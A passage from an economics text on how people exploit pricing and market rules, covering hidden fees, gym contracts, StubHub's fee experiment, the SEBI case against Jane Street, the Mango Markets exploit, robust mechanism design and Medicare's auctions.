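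If only a share α of guests is unaware, competition sets the room price at 100 − 20α. An informed guest's total cost, including the $10 inconvenience of avoiding the fee, is then 110 − 20α. This is less than the rival's $100 if α is greater than 10/20. In general, hidden fees survive if the unaware share exceeds the cost of avoiding the fee divided by the fee.

| Share of guests who are unaware | Room price with hidden fees | Unaware guest's total | Informed guest's total | Total at the honest rival |
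|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| 75% | $85 | $105 | $95 | $100 |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | $100 |
| 25% | $95 | $115 | $105 | $100 |

In the last row, informed guests prefer the honest rival, so hiding the fees no longer works. Hotels then advertise a $90 room with $10 of extras, and everyone pays $100.

When the fees stay hidden, an unaware guest pays $20 for extras they could have avoided for $10, which is a model gap of $10. The hotel breaks even in every row, and the unaware guests' fees pay for the informed guests' cheap rooms. So low profits in an industry are not evidence that its customers understand what they are paying.

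Hidden fees are harder to sustain when customers learn quickly. Suppose a bank charges a $20 fee that each customer faces ten times and can avoid each time for $10 of trouble. Informed customers avoid it every time, which costs them $100 each. If unaware customers pay eight times before they learn, the bank collects $160 from each and can use that money to make its accounts cheaper for everyone. The discount can outweigh the informed customers' $100 only if more than 62.5% of customers are unaware. If people learn after five payments or fewer, an honest bank can win the informed customers no matter how many others are unaware.

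Gabaix and Laibson cite research showing that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. They expect any particular fee to fall as people find out about it, but new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees. A consumer magazine could help people learn faster, since it doesn't need to win the business of the people it educates, but such magazines are often short of money.

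### Paying $17 for a $10 visit

A contract can cost people more than they expect even if it states every price. DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) matched the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 people who joined three health clubs in New England from 1997 onwards. At two of the clubs, a member could pay $70 to $85 a month until they cancelled, buy a year for the price of ten months, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. While members exercised, staff swiped their cards, so the attendance records were unusually accurate.

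Employers subsidised many of the memberships, so the main calculation uses 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 themselves. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, which works out to $17.27 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money by paying per visit. Members who joined early in the study spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership and could have saved an average of $614 by using ten-visit passes.

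Two explanations would mean that these members made no mistake, but neither fits all the evidence. Some people dislike paying for each visit, and others may choose a flat fee because it removes one excuse for staying at home. But monthly members, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the membership. Someone using the fee to make themselves exercise should have cancelled once it stopped working.

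DellaVigna and Malmendier also interviewed 48 people at a shopping mall. The gym users among them expected to go 9.5 times in the next month on average, while members in the club data went 4.2 times. At 9.5 visits, an $80 fee comes to $8.42 a visit, so the monthly contract would have suited people who went as often as they expected. The survey is tiny and covers different people, but it points to overconfidence, the explanation DellaVigna and Malmendier favour. They add that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the other findings.

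Attendance records can't show why the clubs designed their contracts this way. But the clubs sent annual members a card a month before their contracts expired, encouraging them to renew, whereas monthly contracts renewed automatically. Annual members, who had to decide each year whether to renew, paid roughly what they would have paid using ten-visit passes.

### StubHub tests a late fee

StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, tested whether hiding a fee pays. It had shown full prices since January 2014. For part of August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to see prices without its fee of about 15%, which appeared only at checkout. The experiment included several million users. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

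| Effect of showing the fee late | Change |
|---|---|
| Revenue per user | +21% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14% |
| Average amount spent, among buyers | +5% |
| Chance that a buyer stops using the site within 12 months | −3% |

People who saw the lower prices were 19% more likely to select a ticket. Once the fee appeared, they were 45% less likely to complete a purchase from the checkout page, but enough of them bought to raise total sales. They also bought better, more expensive seats, to which Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue.

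A 2012 StubHub experiment varied the fee display by event instead of by user. It covered 99 soccer matches, and people were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for the 33 that showed full prices. That estimate is imprecise, but it matches the 2015 result. If showing fees late raises purchases by 14%, showing them upfront should cut purchases by about 12%.

The 21% doesn't measure what buyers lost, because they received more tickets and better seats for the money. Unlike the hotel's fee, StubHub's was unavoidable, so knowing about it in advance didn't get anyone a bargain.

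### Does someone always exploit a weakness?

George Akerlof, co-author of the looting paper, made a much more general claim with Robert Shiller in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. They define "phishing", in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, as getting people to do things that benefit the phisherman and not the target. In a 2015 interview with the IMF, Akerlof argued that investors are always looking for unusual profits, and that some will look for them in other people's weaknesses. In the resulting "phishing equilibrium", someone takes each such opportunity.

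StubHub fits this account well. While it showed full prices, Ticketmaster and other sites added their fees at the end, so StubHub's tickets would have looked about 15% more expensive for the same final price. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to adding fees at the end. It knew how much more people spent that way, which is strong evidence that the switch was deliberate. It may also have wanted to stop looking more expensive than its rivals, which is the kind of pressure Akerlof and Shiller describe.

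The claim is too strong if it means that sellers exploit every weakness. In the hotel example, a quarter of guests can be unaware of the extra fees and still pay no more than anyone else, because informed guests would avoid a hotel that hid them. A critical review from the Independent Institute objects that many business owners would accept a lower return to avoid earning money unethically. Their restraint protects their own customers, but it doesn't stop a less ethical rival from opening next door, and the curse of debiasing makes it hard for the honest firm to win that rival's customers.

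Revealing fees late in the purchase raised StubHub's revenue by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times, compared with about 22% among new users. This suggests that buyers don't learn quickly from experience, though the comparison is only a rough measure of learning because regular users may differ in other ways, such as income. Gym members seem to have learned more when their contract made them decide whether to renew. Annual members who renewed went 27% more often in their second year than the average annual member had in the first, probably because those who rarely went had left.

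Concern for its reputation probably does little to restrain a firm when rival sites also reveal their fees late in the purchase. StubHub's buyers were slightly less likely to abandon the site after encountering such a fee. Blake and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, since buyers may also have discovered that the service was fast and reliable.

The idea that apparent mistakes are really preferences is more plausible for the gym than for StubHub. A gym member may value something that attendance records don't capture. StubHub randomly assigned visitors to see the fee either from the start or only at checkout, so the two groups should have liked concerts and good seats equally. Some people may have paid the fee once they saw it because searching again was tedious, but they would have chosen differently if they had seen the full price from the start.

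### American and British rules in 2026

Since May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices. *FTC Launches Anticipated Rulemaking on Rental Housing Fee Practices* (Harris, 2026) explains that the rule does not cover other rental housing, though the FTC began considering a rule for that market in March 2026. The FTC can also use its general powers against deception. In October 2026 it sued the retailer Lens.com over mandatory fees missing from its advertised prices and warned 24 health care companies about incomplete prices, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*.

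Britain's ban is broader. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has required traders in general to include unavoidable charges in the headline price. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In November 2025 it opened its first investigations under these powers, into eight companies including StubHub and Gold's Gym.

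In the StubHub experiment, showing the fee from the start brought in about 17% less revenue than revealing it later, which gives a rough forecast of the effect of such rules. The effect on any one site may be smaller when its competitors have to show full prices too.

Neither country's rule would do much about the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example, because its guests can avoid parking and phone charges. Gabaix and Laibson doubted that disclosure would work well for such extras. A printer maker could put the cost of ink per page on the box, but no single number sums up a bank's fees.

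American subscription rules are weaker than the FTC intended. In 2024 it adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. That brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which the seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer refuses. The FTC started again in March 2026 by asking for public comments. Meanwhile it relies on older laws, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists cases against Amazon, Adobe, Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness. New York City's own click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel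 rule takes effect Oct. 1*). The British act also provides for renewal reminders and easy cancellation, but the government postponed those provisions, which were planned for spring 2026.

Easier cancellation would probably recover only part of what the gym members lost. At $80 a month, the 2.3 months between the last visit and the end of the membership cost about $185, less than a third of the average loss of $614. The clubs already let members cancel in person or by letter, so even a small effort apparently delayed them.

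Sellers may soon be able to tell which buyers are unaware. In the hotel example, informed guests get cheap rooms only because the hotel can't identify them and turn them away. If 75% of guests are unaware and one hotel can recognise them, it can offer the usual $85 room price only to them and make $5 on each. If every hotel can do this, competition should bring the unaware guests' room price down to $80, and the informed will lose their discount. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies could face federal charges for secretly basing prices on what they think each customer will pay, according to ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026).

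## Index options in India: moving the price that settles the bet

An options trader can sometimes move the share price or index that determines what the option pays, whereas StubHub could choose when to show its fee but couldn't change how much people liked concerts. The standard way of valuing options assumes that the people who hold them don't influence that price or index.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at the strike. An index option instead pays cash on its last day, called the expiry. A call with a strike of 47,000 pays 200 rupees if the index settles at 47,200 and nothing below 47,000, while a put pays when the index settles below the strike. The settlement level is a reference price, meaning a published price used to settle other contracts. For options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian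 banks, it depends on the average price of the banks' shares over the last half-hour of trading.

### Where option pricing assumes a price-taker

In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a method that values an option by what it would cost to copy its payoff. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 110 or 90 tomorrow. A call with a strike of 100 will pay 10 or nothing. Ignoring interest, a trader can get the same result by borrowing 45 and buying half a share. After repaying the loan, the trader will have 55 − 45 = 10 or 45 − 45 = 0. This takes 5 of the trader's own money, so the call should cost 5.

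This argument uses the price-taker assumption twice. Traders must be able to buy as many half-shares as they like at 100, and whether the share ends at 110 or 90 must not depend on who owns the calls. Someone who buys a million calls for 5 million and can push the share to 110 will collect 10 million.

A seller who has hedged by buying half a share for each call loses nothing when this happens, because the half-share covers the payment. The loss falls on sellers who took the 5 and bought no shares. India seems to have many traders like this. On 17 January 2024, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, but only 26,593 traded futures on the index (contracts to buy or sell it later at a fixed price), and only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the index's largest banks.

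### When moving the price pays

Let E be a trader's exposure, meaning the value of the shares that would gain or lose as much as the options do when the index moves slightly. (Traders call this delta.) If the trader moves the settlement price by a fraction m in the right direction, the options gain about E × m. The move is profitable if

E × m > C,

where C is the cost of causing it.

C depends on what happens to the price after the trader buys. Suppose they buy shares worth Q and the price rises steadily by m as they buy, so that they pay m/2 above the starting price on average. If the price falls back to its starting level before they sell, and their selling pushes it down by another m, they receive m/2 below the starting price on average and lose about Q × m. The condition then reduces to E > Q. Ignoring fees, the scheme is profitable whenever the options exposure is larger than the share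 purchases, however small the move. If the price instead stays up until they sell, and their selling only reverses the original rise, C is close to zero.

Suppose a trader buys shares worth 1 billion, which raises the index by 1%, and loses 10 million buying and reselling them. If the trader also has an options exposure of 5 billion, the options gain 50 million, leaving the trader 40 million ahead. The 50 million is the model gap, because the counterparties pay that much more on the options than they would have if the trader had not moved the index.

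| Options exposure | Gain on options from a 1% move | Loss on shares | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 5 million | 10 million | −5 million |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 10 million | 0 |
| 5 billion | 50 million | 10 million | 40 million |

These figures are based on a constant exposure, but exposure can change quickly on expiry day, when an option's payment may depend on a few points of the index. The reference price is also harder to move because it is averaged over half an hour. If trading is steady, a push that lasts only ten minutes moves the average a third as much as one that lasts the full half hour.

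The size of the options market normally limits the ratio of E to Q. In India that limit was very high. On 17 January 2024, trading in Bank Nifty options, measured by exposure, was 353 times the trading in the shares of the index's 12 banks.

### The allegations against Jane Street

Jane Street is an American firm that trades with its own money. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, barred four of its companies from trading and impounded ₹4,843 crore (₹48.43 billion, or about $570 million). SEBI issued this interim order without first hearing the firm's defence. The full text is in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE).

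SEBI alleges that Jane Street used two trading patterns on days when options expired. In the first, it bought bank shares and futures early in the day, which supported the index, while building a much larger options bet that the index would fall. It then sold the shares and futures. In the second, known as marking the close, it traded heavily towards the end of the day in the direction that favoured its options.

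| Alleged pattern | Index | Days | Profit on index options (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and reverse, 2023–2024 | Bank Nifty | 15 | 3,914 |
| Marking the close, 2023–2024 | Bank Nifty | 3 | 560 |
| Marking the close, May 2025 | Nifty | 3 | 370 |
| Total | | 21 | 4,844 |

The most profitable day was 17 January 2024. Bank Nifty opened 3.2% lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. By 11:47, Jane Street had bought ₹4,370 crore of bank shares and futures and increased its bearish options exposure by ₹32,115 crore, more than seven times as much. While it was buying, it accounted for roughly 15% to 25% of trading in most of the bank stocks. From 11:49 it sold ₹5,372 crore of shares and futures. It lost ₹61.6 crore on its share and futures trades and made ₹735 crore on its options.

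On an exposure of ₹32,115 crore, an index move of 0.19%, or about 90 points, would have covered the ₹61.6 crore loss. The alleged scheme could therefore have been profitable even if Jane Street moved the index only slightly. But the index fell about 2.4% between 9:22 and the close, so most of the ₹735 crore profit could also have come from a correct bet that bank shares would fall.

SEBI tried to measure the effect on prices by comparing each trade's price with that of the trade before it. By this method, Jane Street pushed the index up by 49,048 points during the morning and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. The index itself was only about 47,000, so these can't be lasting effects. Suppose buyers can always buy a share at 100 and sellers can always sell one at 99. If a firm buys 1,000 times, each time just after someone else has sold, the method credits it with raising the price by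 1,000, although the price hasn't changed. The result is good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but the method can't measure how far the firm moved the index.

SEBI's ₹4,843 crore is the whole options profit on the 21 days, including whatever the bets would have earned anyway, so it doesn't estimate the model gap either. If Jane Street's trades had moved the index by 0.5% on 17 January, for example, an exposure of ₹32,115 crore would have gained about ₹161 crore from the move, less than a quarter of that day's profit.

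### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street denies manipulation and repeated the denial before the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It had told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", that is, to adjust its overall exposure. After the order, it told its staff that the trading was basic index arbitrage.

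Prices on 17 January support part of this explanation. *More than arb*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that options were pricing the index more than 500 points above the shares when the market opened. SEBI's own data confirm the gap. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike amounts to agreeing to buy the index at the strike. The strike plus the call price minus the put price is therefore the index level that options traders are assuming. For a strike of 47,000:

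| End of minute | Index calculated from shares | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

An arbitrageur would sell the expensive options and buy the cheap shares, as Jane Street did, and the gap would close. SEBI argues that the share purchases misled options traders into paying too much for calls. But the price of the 47,000 call fell from 480 to 308 rupees during these minutes, while the shares were rising. Options traders seem to have been too optimistic from the start, and Jane Street's purchases seem to have contributed little to their optimism.

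But arbitrage can't explain the size of the options position. It requires roughly equal amounts on each side, and in the first eight minutes Jane Street bought ₹572 crore of the six largest banks' shares and futures against ₹8,751 crore of bearish options exposure. Over the whole morning, its purchases could offset only about a seventh of the exposure it added, and the rest was a bet on a fall. *More than arb* cites a source who said the firm was running parallel strategies, which would fit this pattern. Betting on a fall is legal, so the dispute is about whether Jane Street also traded the shares to make the bet pay.

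SEBI sees the losses on shares and futures, about ₹200 crore over the 15 days of the first pattern, as a sign that those trades were meant only to move the index. The losses are weaker evidence than they look, because a hedge also loses money when the main position wins. Anyone who bought bank shares on the morning of 17 January to offset bearish options would have lost money on the shares when the market fell.

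The afternoon sales are stronger evidence against the arbitrage explanation. An arbitrageur would normally keep the shares until the last half-hour and sell them gradually, to receive about the average price that settles the options. Jane Street started selling before noon and had finished selling some banks' shares before 2 pm. Meanwhile its bearish exposure grew from ₹39,426 crore at 11:47 am to ₹46,621 crore at 1:53 pm. It was adding to its bet, though perhaps only because it expected a further fall.

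The evidence on marking the close is also mixed. On 10 July 2024, Jane Street sold ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures in the last hour while its bearish options exposure rose from ₹27,225 crore to ₹44,154 crore. A firm unwinding a hedge would not have needed the extra options. At the final exposure, each 0.1% fall in the settlement price was worth ₹44 crore to the firm. SEBI describes a sharp late fall in the index, but its own table lists Bank Nifty futures slightly higher at the end of Jane Street's selling (52,312) than at the start (52,283). The firm may still have kept the index lower than it would otherwise have been, but raw prices can't establish whether it did.

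SEBI's selection of days is another weakness. It ranked Jane Street's trading days by profit on Bank Nifty options and picked 17 of the 18 Bank Nifty days from the top 30. This favours days on which the firm's bets succeeded. If Jane Street traded the same way on days when it lost money, an ordinary trading strategy would be a more plausible explanation. The 18 days account for about a tenth of the ₹43,289 crore the firm made on Indian index options between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI accepts that profit alone proves nothing and says it still has to investigate the other days.

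Jane Street also told the tribunal in September 2026 that surveillance reviews by the exchange and SEBI, which had access to the data, had found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. If so, SEBI will find it harder to argue that manipulation is the only reasonable explanation. The earlier reviews aren't decisive, since a closer study can find what a first one missed. SEBI formed a new team in December 2024, after the exchange had submitted its report, and by February 2025 the team suspected manipulation.

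That month the exchange warned Jane Street against large options positions and this kind of trading. On 15 May, the firm bought about ₹7,400 crore of futures on Nifty, India's main share index, and its constituents in the last two hours of trading. Its options exposure swung from ₹17,126 crore bearish at the open to ₹38,297 crore bullish at the close. SEBI calls this defiance. The warning means Jane Street knew how its trades looked to the exchange, but a firm that sincerely thought them lawful might also have continued.

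SEBI lifted the trading ban after Jane Street put the disputed money in escrow. The firm then asked the tribunal to make SEBI hand over detailed order records, including the times, prices and counterparties. SEBI replied that Jane Street already had enough material and should explain its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). SEBI considers the counterparties irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said it was still investigating the case, and there was no final ruling on manipulation.

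### Do the new rules work?

In October 2024 SEBI announced measures against excessive trading on expiry days, including a rule that limited each exchange to weekly options on a single index. This ended weekly options on Bank Nifty. The three days in May 2025 all involve Nifty, whose weekly options continued. The exchange's warning had mentioned trading in shares, and on 15 May Jane Street used only futures. SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this to appear compliant. If the allegations are true, neither SEBI's rule nor the exchange's warning stopped the practice.

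A limit on positions makes the profit condition harder to meet. Since October 2025, SEBI has capped a trader's intraday net exposure in index options at ₹5,000 crore. With that exposure, a trader who lost ₹61.6 crore on shares and futures would have to move the index by 1.2%, rather than 0.19%, to break even. The cap is probably the most effective of the changes because SEBI can enforce it without proving intent, but it may also restrict honest arbitrage.

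Changing how the reference price is calculated is less certain to help. A closing auction collects orders and fills them together at one price. This concentrates trading, so moving the price by a given amount should cost more, but a manipulator no longer has to sustain the move for half an hour. In August 2026 SEBI took action over trading in a closing auction, so auctions evidently still need surveillance.

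In September 2026 SEBI issued an interim order about options on individual stocks, which limits on index options don't cover. SEBI alleges that two related firms used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid stocks and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). Aseem Juneja's blog post *SEBI Catches India's "Jane Street"* (2026) puts the gain at about ₹28 crore over 23 trading days, or about ₹1.2 crore a day, compared with ₹231 crore a day in the Jane Street order. Moving the price of a thinly traded stock takes little money, but its options are usually thinly traded too, which keeps E small. This allegation is also untested, and there is no sign that the firms chose individual stocks because of the new index rules.

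### Mango Markets

A reference price is most vulnerable when it comes from a tiny market but large contracts depend on it. Gas traders in California affected published price indexes during a real shortage. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg similarly affected the reference price of a cryptocurrency that few people traded.

Mango Markets was an online platform where people could trade cryptocurrencies and borrow from other users' deposits. Its software set each user's borrowing limit based on the current market value of their holdings. Eisenberg opened two accounts and had one sell the other a large quantity of futures on MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges whose prices the software used, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. The account that had bought the futures now had a paper profit, and the other had an equal loss. He borrowed about $110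 million against the profit, withdrew the money and abandoned both accounts.

Eisenberg didn't need to find anyone to take the other side of his futures or to sell his tokens at the inflated price. The software accepted his paper profit as collateral, so the depositors bore the loss. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with the platform's users and publicly described his actions as a legal and highly profitable trading strategy.

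A New York jury disagreed in April 2024 and convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge threw out all three verdicts. He ruled that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't establish that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango Markets. The platform had no rule against what he did, and its software had lent him the money without a promise to repay it.

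## Testing a design with theory and laboratory experiments

Anyone who asked what a Mango Markets user with two accounts could do would probably have found the platform's weakness before Eisenberg did. A designer can look for many such gaps before any money depends on the rule, though some show up only in data collected after launch, as with the German banks' default estimates.

### A step-by-step check

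1. List every input to the rule and who controls it.
2. Write down how the rule assumes each party will behave.
3. Relax one assumption at a time. Include the assumptions that participants own one thing each, don't cooperate and have no stake in other markets.
4. For each relaxed assumption, find the deviation that pays participants most and work out what the payer loses.
5. Repair the rule and start again, because a repair can open a new gap.

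Suppose a city wants factories to use less electricity on its busiest days. It pays each factory £300 for every megawatt-hour (MWh) that the factory's use on a peak day falls below its daily average over the previous four days. The city would otherwise spend £300 per MWh on emergency power, so the payment matches the value of a real cut. A typical factory uses 20 MWh a day and can cut 2 MWh at a cost of £400 in lost production. It receives £600 for the cut, a profit of £200.

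The city sets the rate and names the peak day, but anyone can guess the date from a weather forecast. The factory controls all five meter readings. The city assumes that the scheme doesn't change how much electricity factories use on ordinary days, that when one factory uses less, the city uses less, and that factories don't gain from expensive electricity.

| Assumption relaxed | Deviation | Extra profit | City's loss |
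|---|---|---|---|
| Use on ordinary days stays the same | Waste 5 MWh on each of the four days before the peak | £500 | £1,500 |
| Each factory has a different owner | Move 8 MWh of work to the owner's other factory | £2,160 | £2,400 |
| Owners don't cooperate | Move 8 MWh of work to another owner's factory | £1,920 | £2,400 |
| Nobody gains from a high electricity price | Skip the 2 MWh cut | £300 | £0 |

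In the first row, the wasted electricity costs £50 per MWh, or £1,000 in all, and raises the payment by £1,500. Moving work costs £30 per MWh within a company and £60 between companies. In the last row, the owner holds a contract that pays £1,000 for every £1 rise in the peak price. Skipping the cut keeps the price 50p higher, so the owner gives up £200 but gains £500 on the contract. Whoever sold the contract loses that £500, which doesn't appear in the scheme's accounts.

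Joint ownership is the most profitable weakness. The city could add up all the meters that belong to one owner, but two owners who cooperate could still share £1,920. Charging £300 per MWh for increases would remove the profit in both cases, because the second factory would owe exactly what the first one earned. Averaging over more days would remove the profit from wasting electricity. Each MWh added to the average earns £300 and costs £50 for every day the average covers, so the profit disappears at six days, or at twelve if the same days of waste count towards two peaks.

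However, because the scheme now charges for increases, factories that expect to be busy will stay out of it. The table also leaves out a factory that had already planned to close on the peak day. It would collect £6,000 for electricity it was never going to use. Its meter readings would look identical to those of a factory that deserved the £6,000 because it had moved its annual shutdown to the peak day.

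### Rules that work whatever people believe

Economists have tried to build this kind of caution into mechanism design, the theory of how to design rules. The early theory often assumed that the designer and all the participants agreed on the probabilities of each participant's possible valuations, and that everyone knew that everyone agreed. Such "common knowledge" is rare in practice. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson called on theorists to keep weakening the assumption until their results applied to real problems.

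In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, the best bid depends on what the bidder believes about rivals. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $100 and has one rival, who bids half of their own valuation. If the bidder thinks the rival's valuation could be anything up to $100, the best bid is $50. If the bidder thinks it can't exceed $40, a bid just over $20 is enough. The seller's income therefore depends on a belief that the seller can't see. In a Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is $100 in both cases.

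Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) what a designer can achieve without knowing what participants believe about each other. Suppose each person's valuation depends only on their own information, and the designer wants one particular outcome for each set of valuations. Bergemann and Morris proved that a rule can produce those outcomes under every possible set of beliefs only if a strategy-proof rule can produce them too. The result can fail when the goal is looser, for example when several outcomes are acceptable but payments must sum to zero.

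A strategy-proof rule ignores beliefs, so it cannot benefit from them. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) studies when a designer should ignore whatever they can't put probabilities on. In one example, a firm lets a manager allocate money among its divisions. The firm knows how likely each division is to need money but has no idea which divisions the manager favours. If it knew, it could do better by linking the budgets, perhaps with a cap on the total. Without that knowledge, separate budgets give the best worst-case result if the divisions' needs are unrelated.

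Even a designer who cares only about the worst case can sometimes do better than to ignore the unknown. Zhang and Zhou show that when people who look the same to the designer are tempted by different deviations, the designer can sometimes gain by offering them different terms.

Strategy-proofness only protects against a participant who acts alone and has nothing else at stake, which is why owners of several television stations could get round it. Bidders can also get round it by cooperating. If two bidders in a Vickrey auction value a painting at $100 and $90 and the next bid is $30, the winner normally pays $90. If the second bidder agrees to stay away, the winner pays $30 and the two can share the $60 saved. For some problems, no useful strategy-proof rule exists. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a vote can have three or more outcomes and voters may rank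 them in any order, the only strategy-proof voting rule that doesn't involve chance is to let one person decide.

### Prices from a slightly wrong model

When a designer has to rely on a model, even a small error in it can do a lot of damage, as Madarász and Prat (2017) show in *Sellers with misspecified models*. They study a seller who offers a menu of products and prices based on a model of what buyers want. The formulas below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), and the dollar figures apply them to an example from that version.

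Buyers' tastes, t, range evenly from 0 to 2. A standard product is worth $100 to everyone. The seller can also make a special version for any taste y between 1 and 2, which is worth

100 + 100(t − 1) − 200|y − t|

dollars to a buyer with taste t. Nothing costs anything to make. With a perfect model, the seller charges $100 for the standard product and $100 × y for each special version. Half the buyers take the standard product, the others take the version that matches their taste at an average price of $150, and the seller earns $125 per buyer.

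Now suppose the model includes only tastes 0.01 apart, such as 1.50 and 1.51. Its best menu charges $150 for version 1.50, the most a modelled buyer with that taste would pay. A real buyer with a taste of 1.503 values that version at $149.70, 30 cents less than its price, so the buyer takes the standard product and the seller gets $100 instead of $150. Almost everyone with a taste above 1 does the same, and the seller earns only $100 per buyer. A more detailed model doesn't help, because buyers still switch even when the modelled tastes are 0.0001 apart and each special version is overpriced by less than a cent.

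This weakness comes from maximising profit. If a modelled buyer strictly preferred the product meant for them, the seller could raise its price, so the best menu leaves every modelled buyer indifferent between that product and an alternative. The seller loses little if buyers switch to a product that is almost as profitable, but here they switch to one that earns far less.

Madarász and Prat propose keeping the same products but giving buyers back a fixed share of the profit on each. With a 12% discount, version 1.50 costs $132 and the standard product $88. The buyer with a taste of 1.503 now gains $17.70 from the special version and only $12 from the standard one. Taking $12 off every price would not work, because the buyer would gain $11.70 from the special version and $12 from the standard one, and so would still choose the standard one. Madarász and Prat prove that any scheme that starts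 from the model's best menu and adjusts only the prices must include some profit-sharing for the loss to vanish as the model improves.

To choose the discount, let e be the largest possible difference between a real buyer's valuation of any product and the corresponding modelled buyer's valuation. Both e and the amounts that follow are shares of the largest profit possible on a single sale. Suppose the seller gives back a share τ of its profit.

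- At the original prices, the modelled buyer prefers the intended product. A real buyer's comparison of two products can differ from the modelled buyer's by at most 2e.
- If the other product earns π less profit, its discount is smaller by τπ. The real buyer will switch only if τπ is at most 2e, so a switch costs the seller at most 2e/τ.
- The discount itself costs at most τ.

The total, τ + 2e/τ, is smallest when τ = √(2e), where it equals 2√(2e). The best profit in the model can also fall short of the true best profit by up to this amount, so the whole loss is at most 4√(2e).

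| Distance between modelled tastes | e | Discount | Profit from the model's own menu | Profit with the discount | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75% | 12.2% | $100 | about $110 | $27 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0075% | 1.2% | $100 | about $123 | $115 |

The protection costs the seller in the first row 12% of its profit even if the model turns out to be exactly right. Because of the square root, making the model 100 times more accurate makes the discount only ten times smaller. The guarantee is also very cautious, and in the first row it is much lower than what the seller earns by trusting the model. Above all, the seller has to know how wrong the model might be. An agency that thought falling house prices almost impossible would have set e far too low.

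Zhang and Zhou return to the same problem and find the exact menu that does best in the worst case, without requiring the error to be small. Under their conditions, the seller should set prices so that all the real buyers near one modelled buyer choose the same product. These conditions are restrictive. One is that buyers can be ordered so that each values an upgrade more than the buyers before. The special versions above break this condition, because the extra amount buyers will pay for version 1.50 rises with taste up to 1.50 and then falls.

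### Medicare's equipment auction

Economists can work out the best deviation in theory only if they can solve the model. When they can't, they can pay people to take part in a small version of the scheme and observe what they do. Participants keep what they earn, so they have a reason to look for profitable deviations.

Medicare buys equipment such as wheelchairs and oxygen supplies for patients to use at home. In November 2009, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, held auctions in nine metropolitan areas to set the prices. The auctions had two unusual rules. The price was the median of the winning bids, so about half the winners had bid more than they would be paid, and winners could withdraw once they knew the price.

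A bid under these rules gives a supplier the right to sell at whatever price emerges but does not oblige it to sell. A very low bid secures that right for nothing. But if enough suppliers bid low, the price falls below most suppliers' costs and those suppliers withdraw.

According to Caltech, Charles Plott, an experimental economist there, gave his class the problem, and two of his students spent a year on it. In *The CMS Auction*, Merlob, Plott and Zhang (2011) ran four sessions of up to an hour and a half. Two were at Caltech with 12 students each, and two were at the University of Maryland with 16 each. Each student could sell one unit, at a cost drawn at random between 100 and 1,000 points. The buyer wanted seven units, and bids could range from 50 to 1,050 points.

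For comparison, the students also took part in a standard auction, in which bids are binding and every winner receives the lowest losing bid. Bidders in that auction always do best by bidding their true cost. Merlob and colleagues then changed one rule at a time. The competitive price in the table is the cost of the cheapest supplier the buyer doesn't need.

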